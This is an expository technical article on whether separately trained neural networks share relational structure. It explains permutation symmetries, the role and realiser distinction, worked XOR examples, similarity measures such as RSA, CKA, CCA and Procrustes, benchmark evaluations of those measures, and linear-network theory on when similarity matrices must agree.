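# Relational Structure That Recurs Across Separately Trained Neural Networks

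## What it means for networks to share relational structure

An artificial neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers. It consists of layers of simple units called neurons. A neuron multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds the products and a constant (its bias), and applies a fixed rule to the sum. One common rule, ReLU, keeps a positive sum and replaces a negative one with zero. The ordered list of outputs from all the neurons in a layer is that layer's activation vector for a given input. A layer of 96 neurons turns each input into a list of 96 numbers, which it passes to the next layer. A layer's representation of a fixed set of inputs is the set of activation vectors it produces for them.

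Training starts from random weights and adjusts them in many small steps, each of which lowers the network's error on a handful of examples. A number called the random seed sets both the starting weights and the order in which the examples arrive. One complete training is called a training run. Two runs that differ only in their seed produce networks with different weights that often do the job about equally well. Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015), in *Convergent Learning*, trained four image classifiers of the same design from four random starts. The four scored 58.65, 58.73, 58.79 and 58.84 per cent on images held back from training.

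Scores that close raise the question of what the four networks have in common internally. The answer matters for interpretability research, which tries to explain networks by their internal workings, because if every seed produced a different internal organisation, an explanation of one network would hold only for that network. One candidate for what they share is relational structure, meaning facts about how internal states relate to one another, such as which inputs produce similar activation vectors, rather than the value of any single neuron.

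### Why neurons do not match by position

The obvious comparison sets neuron 17 of one network beside neuron 17 of another. It fails for a reason that has nothing to do with what the networks learned. The output of a network with one hidden layer (a layer between input and output) is

$$f(x)=\sum_{j=1}^{n} a_j\,\sigma(w_j\cdot x+b_j)$$

where $w_j$ and $b_j$ are the incoming weights and the bias of neuron $j$, $\sigma$ is the fixed rule, and $a_j$ holds the weights that carry the neuron's activity to the output. A sum does not depend on the order of its terms. Swap neurons 17 and 40, each together with its incoming and outgoing weights, and $f(x)$ is the same for every $x$.

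A layer of $n$ neurons can be ordered in $n!$ ways, so a network with layers of widths $n_1,\ldots,n_L$ has at least $n_1!\times\cdots\times n_L!$ equivalent arrangements. *Interfaces and Modules* (2026) traces this count to Hecht-Nielsen's 1990 work. According to *A Survey of Weight Space Learning* (2026), filters, the counterpart of neurons in many image networks, can be reordered in the same way. The 96 filters in the first layer of Li and colleagues' classifiers alone allow about $10^{150}$ orderings. Random starting weights favour none of these orderings, so a neuron's position carries no information from one run to the next.

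The networks differ by more than the order of their units. Li and colleagues also matched each unit with the unit in the other network whose activity correlated most strongly with its own across the held-back images. In the first layer, some of these correlations were close to 1, while the lowest were only about 0.3. One possible reason, they suggest, is that the two networks may have different numbers of units for the same kind of content. If one has six units for faces and the other has five, for example, one unit is left over.

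Relations among inputs can be compared across networks even when the networks' neurons differ in order or number. In *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023) write a representation as a table with one row per input and one column per neuron. Reordering the neurons shuffles the columns but doesn't change the distance between any two rows. Computing that distance, or another similarity score, for every pair of inputs gives the similarity matrix. Its rows and columns both stand for inputs, so for the same inputs it is the same size whether the layer has 96 neurons or 4,096.

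### Roles and realisers

Philosophers use the terms "role" and "realiser" to describe how things that work differently can do the same job. A role is what something does within a system, specified by what leads to it and what follows from it. A realiser is the particular thing that fills the role. In *Multiple Realizability and the Rise of Deep Learning*, McGrath and Russin (2024) give the example of a chess pawn, which is defined by its starting position and legal moves, whether it is a plastic piece, a coconut in the sand or an icon on a screen.

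Multiple realisability is the thesis that one role can have many realisers. Hilary Putnam brought it into the philosophy of mind in 1967 to oppose the view that every kind of mental state is identical with some kind of brain state. He argued that mammals, reptiles and molluscs all seem capable of pain but are unlikely to share a brain state. Ned Block and Jerry Fodor added in 1972 that ordinary functional kinds such as mousetraps also have many realisers, and Fodor extended the argument in 1974 to sciences such as economics. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability* covers this history in detail. Many of the arguments relied on an analogy with software, which, as the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science explains, runs on different kinds of hardware that share no single physical process.

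In a neural network, the role is a function, and the realiser is the particular weights and activities by which one network carries it out. Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, give an example small enough to follow by hand. They trained 1,000 networks to compute XOR, each with only two hidden ReLU neurons and its own random start. XOR has four inputs, each a pair of numbers that are either −1 or +1, and the right answer is 0 when the signs agree and 1 when they differ. Of the 1,000 networks, 296 reached an error close to zero. Once the researchers had discounted the order and scale of the neurons, a clustering procedure sorted these 296 into six types.

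In one type, with 83 networks, one neuron is active when the second number exceeds the first, and the other when the first exceeds the second. Both neurons are inactive when the inputs have the same sign. The output is the sum of the two activities minus a constant, so it is negative for same-sign inputs (answer 0) and positive for the rest. In another type, with 88 networks, one neuron is active when the sum of the two numbers is positive, and the other when it is negative. Both neurons are inactive when the inputs have different signs, and the output is a constant minus the sum of the two activities. In idealised form, the two types have identical outputs on all four inputs.

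Two systems can differ without being different realisations of the same thing. The Stanford entry gives Lawrence Shapiro's example of two corkscrews that differ only in colour, which count as one realisation of a corkscrew. Two networks that differ only in the order of their neurons also count as one realisation, whereas the two XOR types differ in how they group the inputs internally. Philosophers disagree about which differences matter in general, and anyone who compares networks has to state which ones they count.

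### Realiser-invariance and its four parameters

A relation is realiser-invariant when it holds in every network of a stated class, for stated inputs, up to a stated set of transformations and within a stated tolerance. Changing any of these four conditions may make a true claim false.

This is easy to check in the XOR networks because Theiss and colleagues publish the weights of an idealised network for each type, and the distances between its activation vectors can be calculated from those weights. The table uses their numbering. Type 2 compares the two numbers, and type 5 adds them. In types 1 and 3, both neurons face the same way but have different thresholds.

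| Network | Between the two same-sign inputs | From (+1, −1) to either same-sign input | From (−1, +1) to either same-sign input | Between the two mixed-sign inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type 1 | 0 | 1.41 | 2.00 | 3.16 |
| Type 1, one neuron rescaled | 0 | 1.41 | 3.16 | 4.00 |
| Type 2 | 0 | 1.41 | 1.41 | 2.00 |
| Type 3 | 0 | 2.00 | 1.41 | 3.16 |
| Type 5 | 2.00 | 1.41 | 1.41 | 0 |

The two same-sign inputs produce the same activation vector in types 1 to 3, which account for 140 of the 296 networks, but not in types 4 to 6, which account for the other 156. The claim that these two inputs share a vector is therefore false for the class of networks that solved the task. A weaker claim, that some two inputs with the same answer produce the same vector, is true of all six types.

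The class of networks being compared can also be chosen before seeing the results. In *When Representations Align*, Van Rossem and Saxe (2024) use a theory of training to predict that XOR inputs with the same answer will merge in the hidden layer when the starting weights are small and stay apart when the weights are large. If they are right, the answer to whether the networks share relational structure changes from yes to no when the class is widened from small starting weights to all starting weights.

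An extra input can do the same. The four training points do not include (0, 0). The idealised type 2 network gives −0.71 at that point and the type 5 network gives +0.71. These are opposite answers, so the two networks no longer fill the same role.

The permitted transformations determine which differences between representations the investigator ignores. Klabunde and colleagues review several candidates. Rotations and reflections preserve every distance and angle, uniform scaling multiplies all distances by one factor, and linear maps in general preserve neither distances nor angles. Types 1 and 3 both place the four inputs at three points, the corners of a triangle. If only rotations, reflections and uniform scaling are permitted, the two representations are different, because (+1, −1) is closer to the same-sign corner than the other mixed-sign input is in type 1, and farther from it in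 type 3. If any invertible linear map together with a shift is permitted, they are equivalent, since such a map can carry any triangle onto any other. It cannot make type 5 equivalent to either of them, because it would have to separate two inputs that coincide in type 5.

Trained networks agree only approximately, so a definition of shared structure needs a tolerance. In the first layer of Li and colleagues' classifiers, nearly every unit would have a counterpart in the other network at a correlation cut-off of 0.3, but only the best-matched units would have one at a cut-off close to 1.

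### From neighbours to distances

The weakest relation a researcher might hope to find among activations is neighbour structure, meaning which inputs lie nearest to which, regardless of the exact distances. Types 1, 2 and 3 share this structure. In all three, the same-sign inputs are each other's nearest neighbours, and each mixed-sign input lies nearer to the same-sign inputs than to the other mixed-sign input.

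Matching rank order, the ordering of all the distances from smallest to largest, is a stricter condition than matching neighbours. In type 1 networks, (+1, −1) is closer to the same-sign inputs than (−1, +1) is, while in type 3 networks it is farther away, so the two types have the same neighbours but different rank orders.

Metric geometry, the numerical distances or angles themselves, is the most demanding kind of structure to share, and even networks that compute the same function can differ in it. Doubling the incoming weights and bias of a ReLU neuron doubles its activity, and halving its outgoing weight cancels the change, so the output stays the same for every input. This operation produces the rescaled version of type 1 in the table. Its distances keep their order, but the distance that was 2.00 is now 3.16, while the one that was 1.41 is unchanged, so no uniform scaling restores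 the original.

Equal distances guarantee the same order of distances, and the same order guarantees the same neighbours, but the reverse is not true in either case. Two networks can therefore have the same neighbours but different distances, so a difference in distances is not evidence against shared neighbours. Much of the apparent disagreement about whether networks "have the same representation" could come from people testing different ones of these three properties.

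Relations can also hold among weights. In all six XOR types, the incoming weight vectors of the two neurons lie along a single line, pointing the same way or opposite ways. The similarity matrices of types 1 to 3 are nearly uncorrelated with those of types 4 to 6, so in this case the relation among weights covers a wider class of networks than the relations among activations do. A feature is a property of inputs to which a network responds, often by shifting the activation vector in a particular direction, and the angles between these directions are also relations. The direction for dogs might be closer to the one for wolves than to the one for lorries in run after run.

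### Recurrence, use and content

A claim of shared structure conflates three questions that need separate evidence: whether the structure recurs across networks, whether each network uses it, and whether it determines what the internal states are about.

Networks can share a relational structure without using it to compute their outputs. Theiss and colleagues take an XOR network and add a neuron whose outgoing weight is zero. The neuron cannot affect the output, but its activity still enters the similarity matrix. By duplicating such a neuron and rescaling the copies, they move the matrix toward that of a network from the opposite group of types without changing the function. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, had already proved that in two-layer linear networks the same function can arise from different hidden representations and the same representations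 can support different functions. Comparing activations can therefore show that a structure recurs, but to learn whether a network uses it, a researcher has to alter the structure and see whether the output changes.

It is harder still to tell what the states are about, as the table shows. Without the names of the inputs, the distances for type 2 and type 5 are identical. Each type has four items, two of which coincide while the other two lie 2.00 apart, and every remaining distance is 1.41. These distances don't determine whether the coinciding pair is the same-sign inputs or the mixed-sign ones.

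## Measures of similarity and what each one ignores

Researchers usually compare two representations by computing a single similarity score. Klabunde and colleagues survey more than thirty formulas for this score. These formulas can give the same pair of networks very different scores, largely because each formula ignores certain differences between representations, and the ignored differences vary from one formula to another.

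### Which differences count as nothing

Let $X$ be the table of one layer's activations, with a row for each of $n$ inputs and a column for each neuron, and let $Y$ be the other network's table for the same inputs. A measure ignores, or is invariant to, a transformation if applying the transformation to $X$ or $Y$ never changes the score.

Most papers consider six groups of transformations. The narrowest is reordering the neurons. Orthogonal transformations, $X \mapsto XQ$ with $Q^\top Q = I$, are the rotations and reflections, including every reordering. Uniform scaling multiplies the whole table by one positive number, and a translation adds the same vector to every row. Invertible linear maps, $X \mapsto XM$, cover rotation, scaling and any stretching or shearing that can be undone. Affine maps combine an invertible linear map with a translation, so they include all the others.

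A measure that ignores a group of transformations cannot distinguish two representations if some transformation in the group turns one into the other. Choosing a measure therefore means choosing which differences between representations to ignore, so XOR types 1 and 3 are different representations under some measures and the same under others.

Raghu and colleagues argued in 2017 that a similarity measure should ignore every invertible linear map of a layer's activations. The next layer multiplies the activations $X$ by its weights $W$. For any invertible matrix $M$, replacing $X$ with $XM$ and $W$ with $M^{-1}W$ leaves the product $XW$ unchanged. Nothing downstream changes either, so the two versions of the layer seem to be the same.

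*Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) raised two objections, one of which is a theorem about measures that ignore all invertible linear maps. Suppose a layer has at least as many neurons as there are inputs, and its activation vectors for those inputs are linearly independent. Then some invertible $M$ turns its activation table $X$ into any other table of the same size that meets this condition, so these measures must give every such pair the same score. With 4,096 neurons and 1,000 images, any two layers with linearly independent activation vectors would match perfectly.

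Their other objection is that stretching a layer's activations changes what the network learns next, because gradient descent, the usual training procedure, learns fastest along the directions in which its inputs vary most. Kornblith and colleagues also found that networks from different random starts had similar directions of largest variation, and a measure that ignores stretching misses this similarity. They recommend ignoring rotations, reflections and uniform scaling, but not all linear maps. Rotations are safe to ignore because the usual random starting weights favour no direction.

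### Five ways to compute a score

Representational similarity analysis (RSA), which Nikolaus Kriegeskorte and colleagues introduced in neuroscience in 2008, compares similarity matrices. Each matrix $S$ is symmetric, so only $n(n-1)/2$ of its entries matter (six for four inputs). RSA strings them into a list $v(S)$ and compares the two networks' lists:

$$\mathrm{RSA}(X,Y)=s_{\text{out}}\big(v(S_X),\,v(S_Y)\big)$$

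Kriegeskorte and colleagues used Pearson (linear) correlation between activation vectors within a network, and Spearman correlation, which compares only rank order, for $s_{\text{out}}$. What RSA ignores depends on both choices. If Euclidean distance replaces Pearson correlation, RSA ignores rotations, reflections, translations and uniform scaling. Spearman correlation also makes it ignore any other distortion that preserves the order of the distances.

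Centred kernel alignment (CKA), which Kornblith and colleagues proposed for neural networks, begins by subtracting from each neuron's activities their mean. In its linear version the score is

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\lVert Y^\top X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^\top Y\rVert_F}$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The numerator looks like a comparison of neurons, but it equals a comparison of inputs: take the dot product of two inputs' activation vectors in one network, multiply it by the dot product of the same two inputs in the other, and add up the results over all pairs. Linear CKA is 1 when the two matrices of dot products are proportional. It ignores rotations, reflections, translations and uniform scaling.

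Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) finds the weights $a_1$ and $b_1$ for which the weighted sums of neurons $Xa_1$ and $Yb_1$ correlate as strongly as possible. It then finds the next-best pair of sums that is uncorrelated with the first, and so on. The score is the mean of these correlations or of their squares. Because the weights can take any values, CCA ignores all invertible affine maps.

Kornblith and colleagues put CCA and CKA in a common form that shows how they differ. Split each representation into its principal components, the directions of greatest variation in order of size. Let $u_i$ and $v_j$ be the patterns that the components trace across the inputs in the two networks, with sizes $\lambda_i$ and $\mu_j$, and let $p$ be the number of neurons in the narrower layer. Then

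$$R^2_{\mathrm{CCA}}=\frac{1}{p}\sum_{i,j}\langle u_i,v_j\rangle^2,\qquad \mathrm{CKA}=\frac{\sum_{i,j}\lambda_i\mu_j\langle u_i,v_j\rangle^2}{\sqrt{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_j\mu_j^2}}$$

CCA counts every component equally, including tiny ones that may be noise, whereas CKA weights each component by its size. Two variants of CCA lie between them. Singular vector CCA (SVCCA) first discards the smallest components, usually keeping enough to explain 99 per cent of the variance. Projection-weighted CCA (PWCCA) keeps every component but gives more weight to the correlations that account for more of the original activity.

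Procrustes measures lay one representation on top of the other and record what is left over. The orthogonal Procrustes distance is

$$d(X,Y)=\min_{Q^\top Q=I}\lVert XQ-Y\rVert_F$$

Procrustes distance ignores only rotations and reflections. Most users first centre both tables of activations and scale them to unit size, so that it ignores translations and uniform scaling too. In 2021, Williams and colleagues generalised it to a family of shape metrics, which measure the angle between the two tables after the best rotation. One of these has an adjustable setting, $\alpha$. At $\alpha=1$ it ignores rotations, translations and scaling. At $\alpha=0$ it first equalises the variance in all directions, and so ignores every affine map, as CCA does. These metrics obey the triangle inequality (the distance from network A to network C never exceeds A to B plus B to C), so they are suitable for mapping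 a whole collection of networks.

Neighbour measures discard even more. For each input $i$, find the $k$ inputs nearest to it in each network, and call these sets $N_X(i)$ and $N_Y(i)$. The Jaccard score is

$$\frac{|N_X(i)\cap N_Y(i)|}{|N_X(i)\cup N_Y(i)|}$$

averaged over all inputs. Being a neighbour is not always reciprocal, since an isolated input has a nearest neighbour that may itself have several closer ones. Some measures therefore count only mutual nearest neighbours, pairs in which each input is among the other's $k$ nearest. One such measure, CKNNA, comes from Huh and colleagues (2024). As *RL's Razor* (2025) sets it out, it applies the CKA formula only to pairs that are mutual neighbours in both networks. If every pair qualifies, the result is ordinary CKA.

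### Four inputs in two networks

Suppose a layer has one neuron. Inputs A, B, C and D produce activities of 0, 1, 3 and 7 in one network and 0, 1, 10 and 100 in another. The six distances between pairs of inputs are as follows.

| Network | A–B | B–C | A–C | C–D | B–D | A–D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 7 |
| Second | 1 | 9 | 10 | 90 | 99 | 100 |

Both rows rise from left to right, so the distances have the same rank order and every input has the same nearest neighbour in both networks. Any measure that uses only this order must give a perfect match, including one that compares minimum spanning trees, the shortest sets of links that join all the inputs. But the metric geometry differs. The distance between A and B is 14 per cent of the largest distance in the first network and 1 per cent in the second.

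With a single neuron, linear CKA is the squared correlation between the two lists of activities, which here is $425.75^2/(28.75\times 7020.75)\approx 0.90$. The next table compares this pair's scores with those for XOR types 1 and 3, calculated from the distances given earlier. The Procrustes row gives the squared distance after centring and scaling, so 0 means identical and 2 is the maximum. In the other rows, 1 means identical.

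| Measure | Four inputs | XOR types 1 and 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Jaccard, one nearest neighbour | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| RSA (Euclidean, Spearman) | 1.00 | 0.52 |
| Linear CKA | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Mean CCA | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Procrustes distance, squared | 0.10 | 0.07 |

RSA gives the four-input pair a perfect score and the XOR pair only 0.52, while CCA scores the XOR pair higher than the four-input pair, at 1. These scores are all correct, because RSA and CCA measure different properties. RSA is lower for the XOR pair because types 1 and 3 swap which mixed-sign input lies closer to the same-sign corner. CCA is unaffected by the swap because a linear map can undo it.

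A measure's name does not always show what the measure ignores. CKNNA selects pairs of inputs by neighbourhood, but its score on those pairs depends on dot products measured from the mean. In the four-input example with $k=2$, the two networks have identical neighbourhoods, yet CKNNA is only 0.61. The score is below 1 because input C lies just above the average activity in the first network and well below it in the second, so its dot products with A and B change sign.

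### If every smooth change of coordinates counts as nothing

Each measure so far treats some features of the coordinate system, such as relative lengths, as meaningful. A forum post, *Coordinate-Free Interpretability Theory*, examines what would remain if interpretability allowed any smooth, reversible change of coordinates at any layer, including nonlinear ones. Such a change doesn't affect the network's behaviour, because the next layer's function can be redefined to undo it first. This extends Raghu and colleagues' argument from linear changes of coordinates to all smooth, reversible ones.

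The post first considers how a layer behaves near a single input. There, a matrix called the Jacobian closely approximates how a small change in the layer's input changes its output. Changing coordinates before and after the layer multiplies the Jacobian on both sides by invertible matrices. The investigator can choose these matrices to turn the Jacobian into any other matrix of the same dimensions and rank, where the rank is the number of independent directions that pass through the layer. So the rank is the only local property that stays the same under every change of coordinates. If a layer maps 512 numbers to 512 numbers but its Jacobian has rank 22 everywhere, the layer passes its information through a 22-number summary, whichever coordinates are used.

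The post uses a function on five labels to show what survives globally. If three labels lead to one output and two lead to another, no relabelling can produce a function that splits them four and one, so the sizes of the groups survive. For continuous activations, size is no longer meaningful, because a smooth map can stretch a short interval into an infinite line. The surviving property is the topology of each group of inputs that share an output, such as whether the group forms a line, a circle or two separate pieces.

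Very little of the structure that similarity measures report would survive every smooth reversible map of a layer's activations. In a layer with two or more neurons, such a map can carry any four distinct points to any other four distinct points. Distances, rank orders and nearest neighbours can therefore all change, and for a finite set of inputs, the maps preserve only which inputs coincide. XOR types 1, 2 and 3 would become identical, while type 5 would remain different because it merges a different pair of inputs.

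Sparsity, the property that only a few elements are active or connected at a time, is also lost. Some choice of coordinates makes any layer's function sparse, so finding sparsity would reveal nothing about the network. The post treats this loss as too great, with a guess that low-dimensional summaries would unlock a bit less than half of interpretability and that topology would add a small part more.

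The allowed changes therefore need a limit, and the post suggests looking for one in the structure of the data, the random starting weights or the training procedure. Its author favours a criterion connected with the starting weights, under which a coordinate system counts only if small changes to the weights leave it roughly intact. One commenter pointed out that ReLU acts on each neuron separately and so already favours the neurons' own axes. The author replied that this is no longer enough once curved coordinates are allowed. Another commenter proposed permitting only changes that produce a neural network of the same kind. For ReLU networks, this commenter noted, that leaves only reordering and rescaling of neurons, except in a set of unusual networks towards which training may push real ones.

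### Tests against known differences

Nobody knows the true similarity of two trained networks, so researchers test measures on cases where they have independent reason to expect a particular answer. Kornblith and colleagues trained ten image classifiers of identical design from different random starts, then used each measure to match every layer of one network to the most similar layer of another. They expected layers at the same depth to match. With linear CKA, this happened 99.3 per cent of the time, compared with 45.4 per cent for linear regression and between 1.4 and 15.1 per cent for the versions of CCA. The gap was much narrower in Transformers, the design behind most language models, where every measure did reasonably well.

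Passing this test shows that a measure can disregard the random seed, but a measure that detects few differences of any kind could also pass. *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (Ding, Denain and Steinhardt, 2021) therefore tests whether measures are both specific, meaning that they do not respond to unimportant changes, and sensitive, meaning that they do respond to important ones.

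The specificity test compared pairs of 12-layer BERT language models that differed only in their training seed. By PWCCA, layer 7 of one model was farther from layer 7 of the other than from any other layer of its own network. CKA did better, placing the other model's layer 7 closer than the network's own layers 4 and 10. Procrustes was in between, since it could tell layers apart only when they were four or five layers from each other.

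The measures ranked in the opposite order for sensitivity. Ding and colleagues deleted principal components from BERT's last layer, smallest first, and trained a simple classifier on what remained to label film-review sentences as positive or negative. Accuracy began at 80 per cent, where chance was 50. They then asked how many components they had to delete before each measure gave a larger difference than it gave between models trained from different seeds. PWCCA needed about 55 per cent of them deleted, by which point accuracy had dropped to 75 per cent. Procrustes needed about 85 per cent, with accuracy at 70, and CKA needed 97 per cent, with accuracy at 63. CKA was the least sensitive because its formula multiplies the sizes of the components, so the few largest dominate the score.

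Ding and colleagues then used measured performance in place of these expectations. They collected representations that varied in known ways, recorded how well each one (or its network) performed, and computed the rank correlation between differences in performance and the distances each measure gave. When depth and seed varied, the correlations on one language task were 0.88 for CKA, 0.86 for Procrustes and 0.76 for PWCCA. When seed and deleted components varied, the correlations were 0.75 for CKA, 0.86 for Procrustes and 0.87 for PWCCA.

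Another 100 BERT models differed only in the seed of their final training stage. They performed about equally well on familiar data, but their accuracy on one set of misleading sentence pairs ranged from 0 to nearly 60 per cent. All three measures tracked these differences to some degree (PWCCA 0.57, Procrustes 0.55, CKA 0.46), even though the representations came from familiar data only. Some of PWCCA's sensitivity to the seed, which had looked like a fault, therefore reflected real differences in behaviour.

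All three measures did badly on the hardest benchmark, which varied the seeds of both training stages. No correlation exceeded 0.24 on a stress test with antonyms or 0.12 on one with numbers. For image classifiers on corrupted pictures, none exceeded 0.06.

Another weakness of CKA, which Davari and colleagues examined in 2022, is that a few inputs can determine the score. Suppose a one-neuron layer gives three inputs the activities 0, 1 and 3 in one network and 3, 0 and 1 in another. Linear CKA is 0.25. Adding a fourth input with activity 100 in both networks raises CKA to 0.998, though the networks agree no better than before about the original three. Anyone who reports a high CKA should check whether it survives the removal of the most extreme inputs.

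In 2022, Cui and colleagues raised the problem that layers can inherit similarity from their inputs. A layer that only rotates its input reproduces the input's similarity matrix, so two untrained layers that apply different random rotations to the same inputs have a CKA of exactly 1. Null calibration corrects a score using the score obtained after shuffling how inputs are paired. It does not remove this inherited agreement, because the shuffling destroys the agreement in the baseline. A comparison with untrained networks is more informative. In Kornblith and colleagues' image classifiers, similarity between trained and untrained networks was much lower than similarity between trained ones, so the inputs alone did not account for the high scores.

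### The ReSi benchmark

The widest comparison is *ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark that applies 24 measures to 14 network designs and seven datasets of images, text and graphs (data in the form of linked items, such as a social network). Four of its six tests rely on differences that the researchers built in. For three of these, they trained groups of five networks. Depending on the test, the groups differed in how many of the labels were random (from none to all), whether the data contained a misleading shortcut, or how much artificial variation the training examples had. A good measure should give higher similarity within a group than between groups. The fourth test checks whether similarity between layers falls as the distance between them grows.

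The remaining two tests use the networks' predictions. For each design and dataset, the researchers trained ten networks that differed only in the seed, which gives 45 pairs. One test asks whether a measure gives lower similarity to pairs that differ more in accuracy. The other asks whether it gives lower similarity to pairs that differ more in the class probabilities they assign to each input. The table gives rank correlations for five familiar measures in three example settings: GraphSAGE, a network for graph data, on the Flickr dataset; BERT on film reviews; and ResNet18, an image classifier, on 100 classes of photographs. A positive value means that the measure tended to give lower similarity to pairs that differed more. For most measures, values below about 0.3 are not statistically significant.

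| Measure | Accuracy: graphs | Accuracy: text | Accuracy: images | Outputs: graphs | Outputs: text | Outputs: images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PWCCA | −0.05 | −0.33 | −0.02 | 0.38 | −0.32 | 0.13 |
| Procrustes | 0.28 | −0.14 | 0.21 | 0.63 | 0.40 | 0.24 |
| Linear CKA | 0.27 | −0.06 | 0.36 | 0.58 | 0.48 | 0.30 |
| RSA | 0.32 | −0.23 | 0.06 | 0.63 | 0.44 | 0.12 |
| Jaccard | 0.28 | 0.17 | −0.11 | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.36 |

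Only two of the 15 accuracy correlations were significant in the expected direction. The measures did better on outputs, where every measure except PWCCA passed for both graphs and text, and CKA and Jaccard also passed for images.

On the tests with built-in differences, a measure's success depended heavily on the kind of network. CKA and Jaccard scored a perfect 1.00 at separating ResNet18 networks trained on different proportions of random labels, but only 0.59 and 0.35 on the same test with BERT. PWCCA ordered BERT's layers perfectly, but its correlation on ResNet18's layers was only 0.11. Across all the tests, CKA ranked first for text, eighth for images and eleventh for graphs. Jaccard, which researchers had rarely used for this purpose, was the best overall for images, and Procrustes was consistently in the top half.

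How the tables are prepared before a measure is applied can decide the result. ReSi includes two Procrustes distances that differ only in whether each representation is first scaled to unit size. In the test of random labels on BERT, the scaled version scored 0.49 and the unscaled one 0.86. On GraphSAGE's outputs, the scaled version scored 0.63 and the unscaled one −0.18. Whether to ignore overall size is one of the choices described at the start of this section, and here it mattered more than many choices between measures.

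A low correlation on the prediction-based tests can mean that the similarity measure is poor, or that the networks differ internally in ways that do not affect their answers. If two networks give different outputs, their representations must differ at some layer, unless the final classifying step accounts for the whole difference. But networks with different representations can give the same outputs. In the XOR networks, Theiss and colleagues greatly changed a similarity matrix by adding neurons that had no effect on the output. A measure that correctly detected such a difference would score worse on these tests.

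Khandait and Gerken (2026), in *From Layers to Networks*, returned to these tests with measures that combine several layers. The measures turn each layer's similarity matrix into a table of probabilities for a random walk, in which a step between two inputs is more likely if the layer gives them similar activations. Multiplying the tables of several layers gives more weight to pairs of inputs that are linked through all of them. AD-CKA applies the CKA formula to the two networks' products, and AD-DistCorr does the same with distance correlation, a measure related to CKA.

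On the accuracy test for BERT, AD-CKA reached 0.43, against 0.35 for the best of ReSi's 24 measures. On the output test for SmolLM2, a larger language model, AD-DistCorr reached 0.74, against 0.57 for the best older measure. But on the output test for BERT, the new measures reached at most 0.40, while an older neighbour measure reached 0.56. Khandait and Gerken also used different sets of layers for different designs and tests, so some of the gain may come from the freedom to choose layers.

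In their tables for seven image classifiers, a measure's result on one design is a poor predictor of its result on another. On the accuracy test, linear CKA's correlation ranged from 0.36 for ResNet18 to −0.26 for ViT-B/32, an image Transformer. Jaccard was the most consistent measure on the output test, with positive correlations for six designs and −0.30 for the seventh. On Ding and colleagues' hardest benchmark, AD-CKA raised the best correlation from 0.24 to 0.41 for antonyms and from 0.12 to 0.20 for numbers.

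## What theory says about when relational structure must recur

A similarity score describes only the networks it compares. Determining whether other pairs would also match requires a proof that covers a whole class of networks, and such proofs exist for some simplified models. In most of these models, two networks can learn the same function without sharing distances or even neighbours, unless something else about the training or the data constrains them.

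### Two linear layers

The simplest useful case is a linear network, which has no ReLU or other fixed rule between its layers. With two layers, it turns an input $x$ into a hidden vector $h$ and then an output $y$:

$$h=W_1x,\qquad y=W_2h=W_2W_1x$$

Raghu and colleagues argue that replacing $W_1$ with $GW_1$ and $W_2$ with $W_2G^{-1}$, for any invertible matrix $G$, leaves the function unchanged. But each hidden vector $h$ becomes $Gh$, so the dot product of the hidden vectors for inputs $i$ and $j$ becomes $h_i^\top G^\top G\,h_j$ instead of $h_i^\top h_j$. If the hidden vectors span the layer, the two dot products are equal for every pair of inputs only when $G^\top G=I$, so $G$ must be a rotation or a reflection.

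A linear network whose two weight matrices are both the 2 × 2 identity copies its input. For the inputs $a=(1,0)$, $b=(0,1)$ and $c=(1,0.8)$, $c$ lies 0.80 from $a$ and 1.02 from $b$ in the hidden layer, so $a$ is its nearest neighbour. Replacing the first matrix with $G=\mathrm{diag}(1/3,\,3)$ and the second with $G^{-1}$ shrinks the first hidden coordinate and stretches the second. The network still copies its input exactly, but $c$ is now 2.40 from $a$ and 0.69 from $b$, so its nearest neighbour is $b$. The function a linear network computes therefore does not determine even which inputs are nearest neighbours in its hidden layer.

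The two networks differ in the size of their weights. The squared weights add up to 4 in the first and to about 18.2 in the second. Weight decay, a common addition to training, penalises this sum, and here it would leave only one structure. Let $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$ be the factors by which $G$ stretches its two principal directions. After the change, the sum of squared weights is

$$\sigma_1^2+\frac{1}{\sigma_1^2}+\sigma_2^2+\frac{1}{\sigma_2^2}$$

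For any positive $\sigma$, the quantity $\sigma^2+1/\sigma^2$ is at least 2, and it equals 2 only when $\sigma=1$. The total therefore reaches its minimum of 4 only if $G$ neither stretches nor shrinks any direction. Every network that copies its input with the smallest possible weights therefore has the same distances between its hidden representations.

The argument extends to any linear function. Every matrix factors as $USV^\top$, where the columns of $V$ are input directions, the columns of $U$ are output directions, and the diagonal matrix $S$ gives how strongly each input direction drives its output direction. The smallest weights that compute this function are $W_1=R\sqrt{S}\,V^\top$ and $W_2=U\sqrt{S}\,R^\top$, where $R$ is an arbitrary rotation or reflection. The hidden dot product of inputs $i$ and $j$ is then $x_i^\top VSV^\top x_j$. $R$ cancels, so two such networks can have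 quite different neurons but the same similarity matrix.

### Small and large starting weights

Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018) used this result in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* to explain why networks might agree without any explicit penalty. Their linear networks learned the properties of items, for example that a canary can fly and a salmon can swim. Two networks that started from small random weights had nearly identical similarity matrices after training, even though their individual neurons responded differently. Two others that started from large random weights also learned the same function, but their similarity matrices differed.

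The reason is a conservation law that *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis* (Ziyin and Chuang, 2025) sets out for linear networks. If gradient descent takes vanishingly small steps, the matrix $W_2^\top W_2-W_1W_1^\top$ stays constant throughout training. In the example above, it is zero for the first network and $\mathrm{diag}(8.9,\,-8.9)$ for the second. If a network starts with tiny weights, this matrix starts and stays close to zero, so the two layers remain nearly balanced, as in the smallest-weight solution. If a network starts with large, unbalanced weights, it keeps that imbalance, which depends on the seed.

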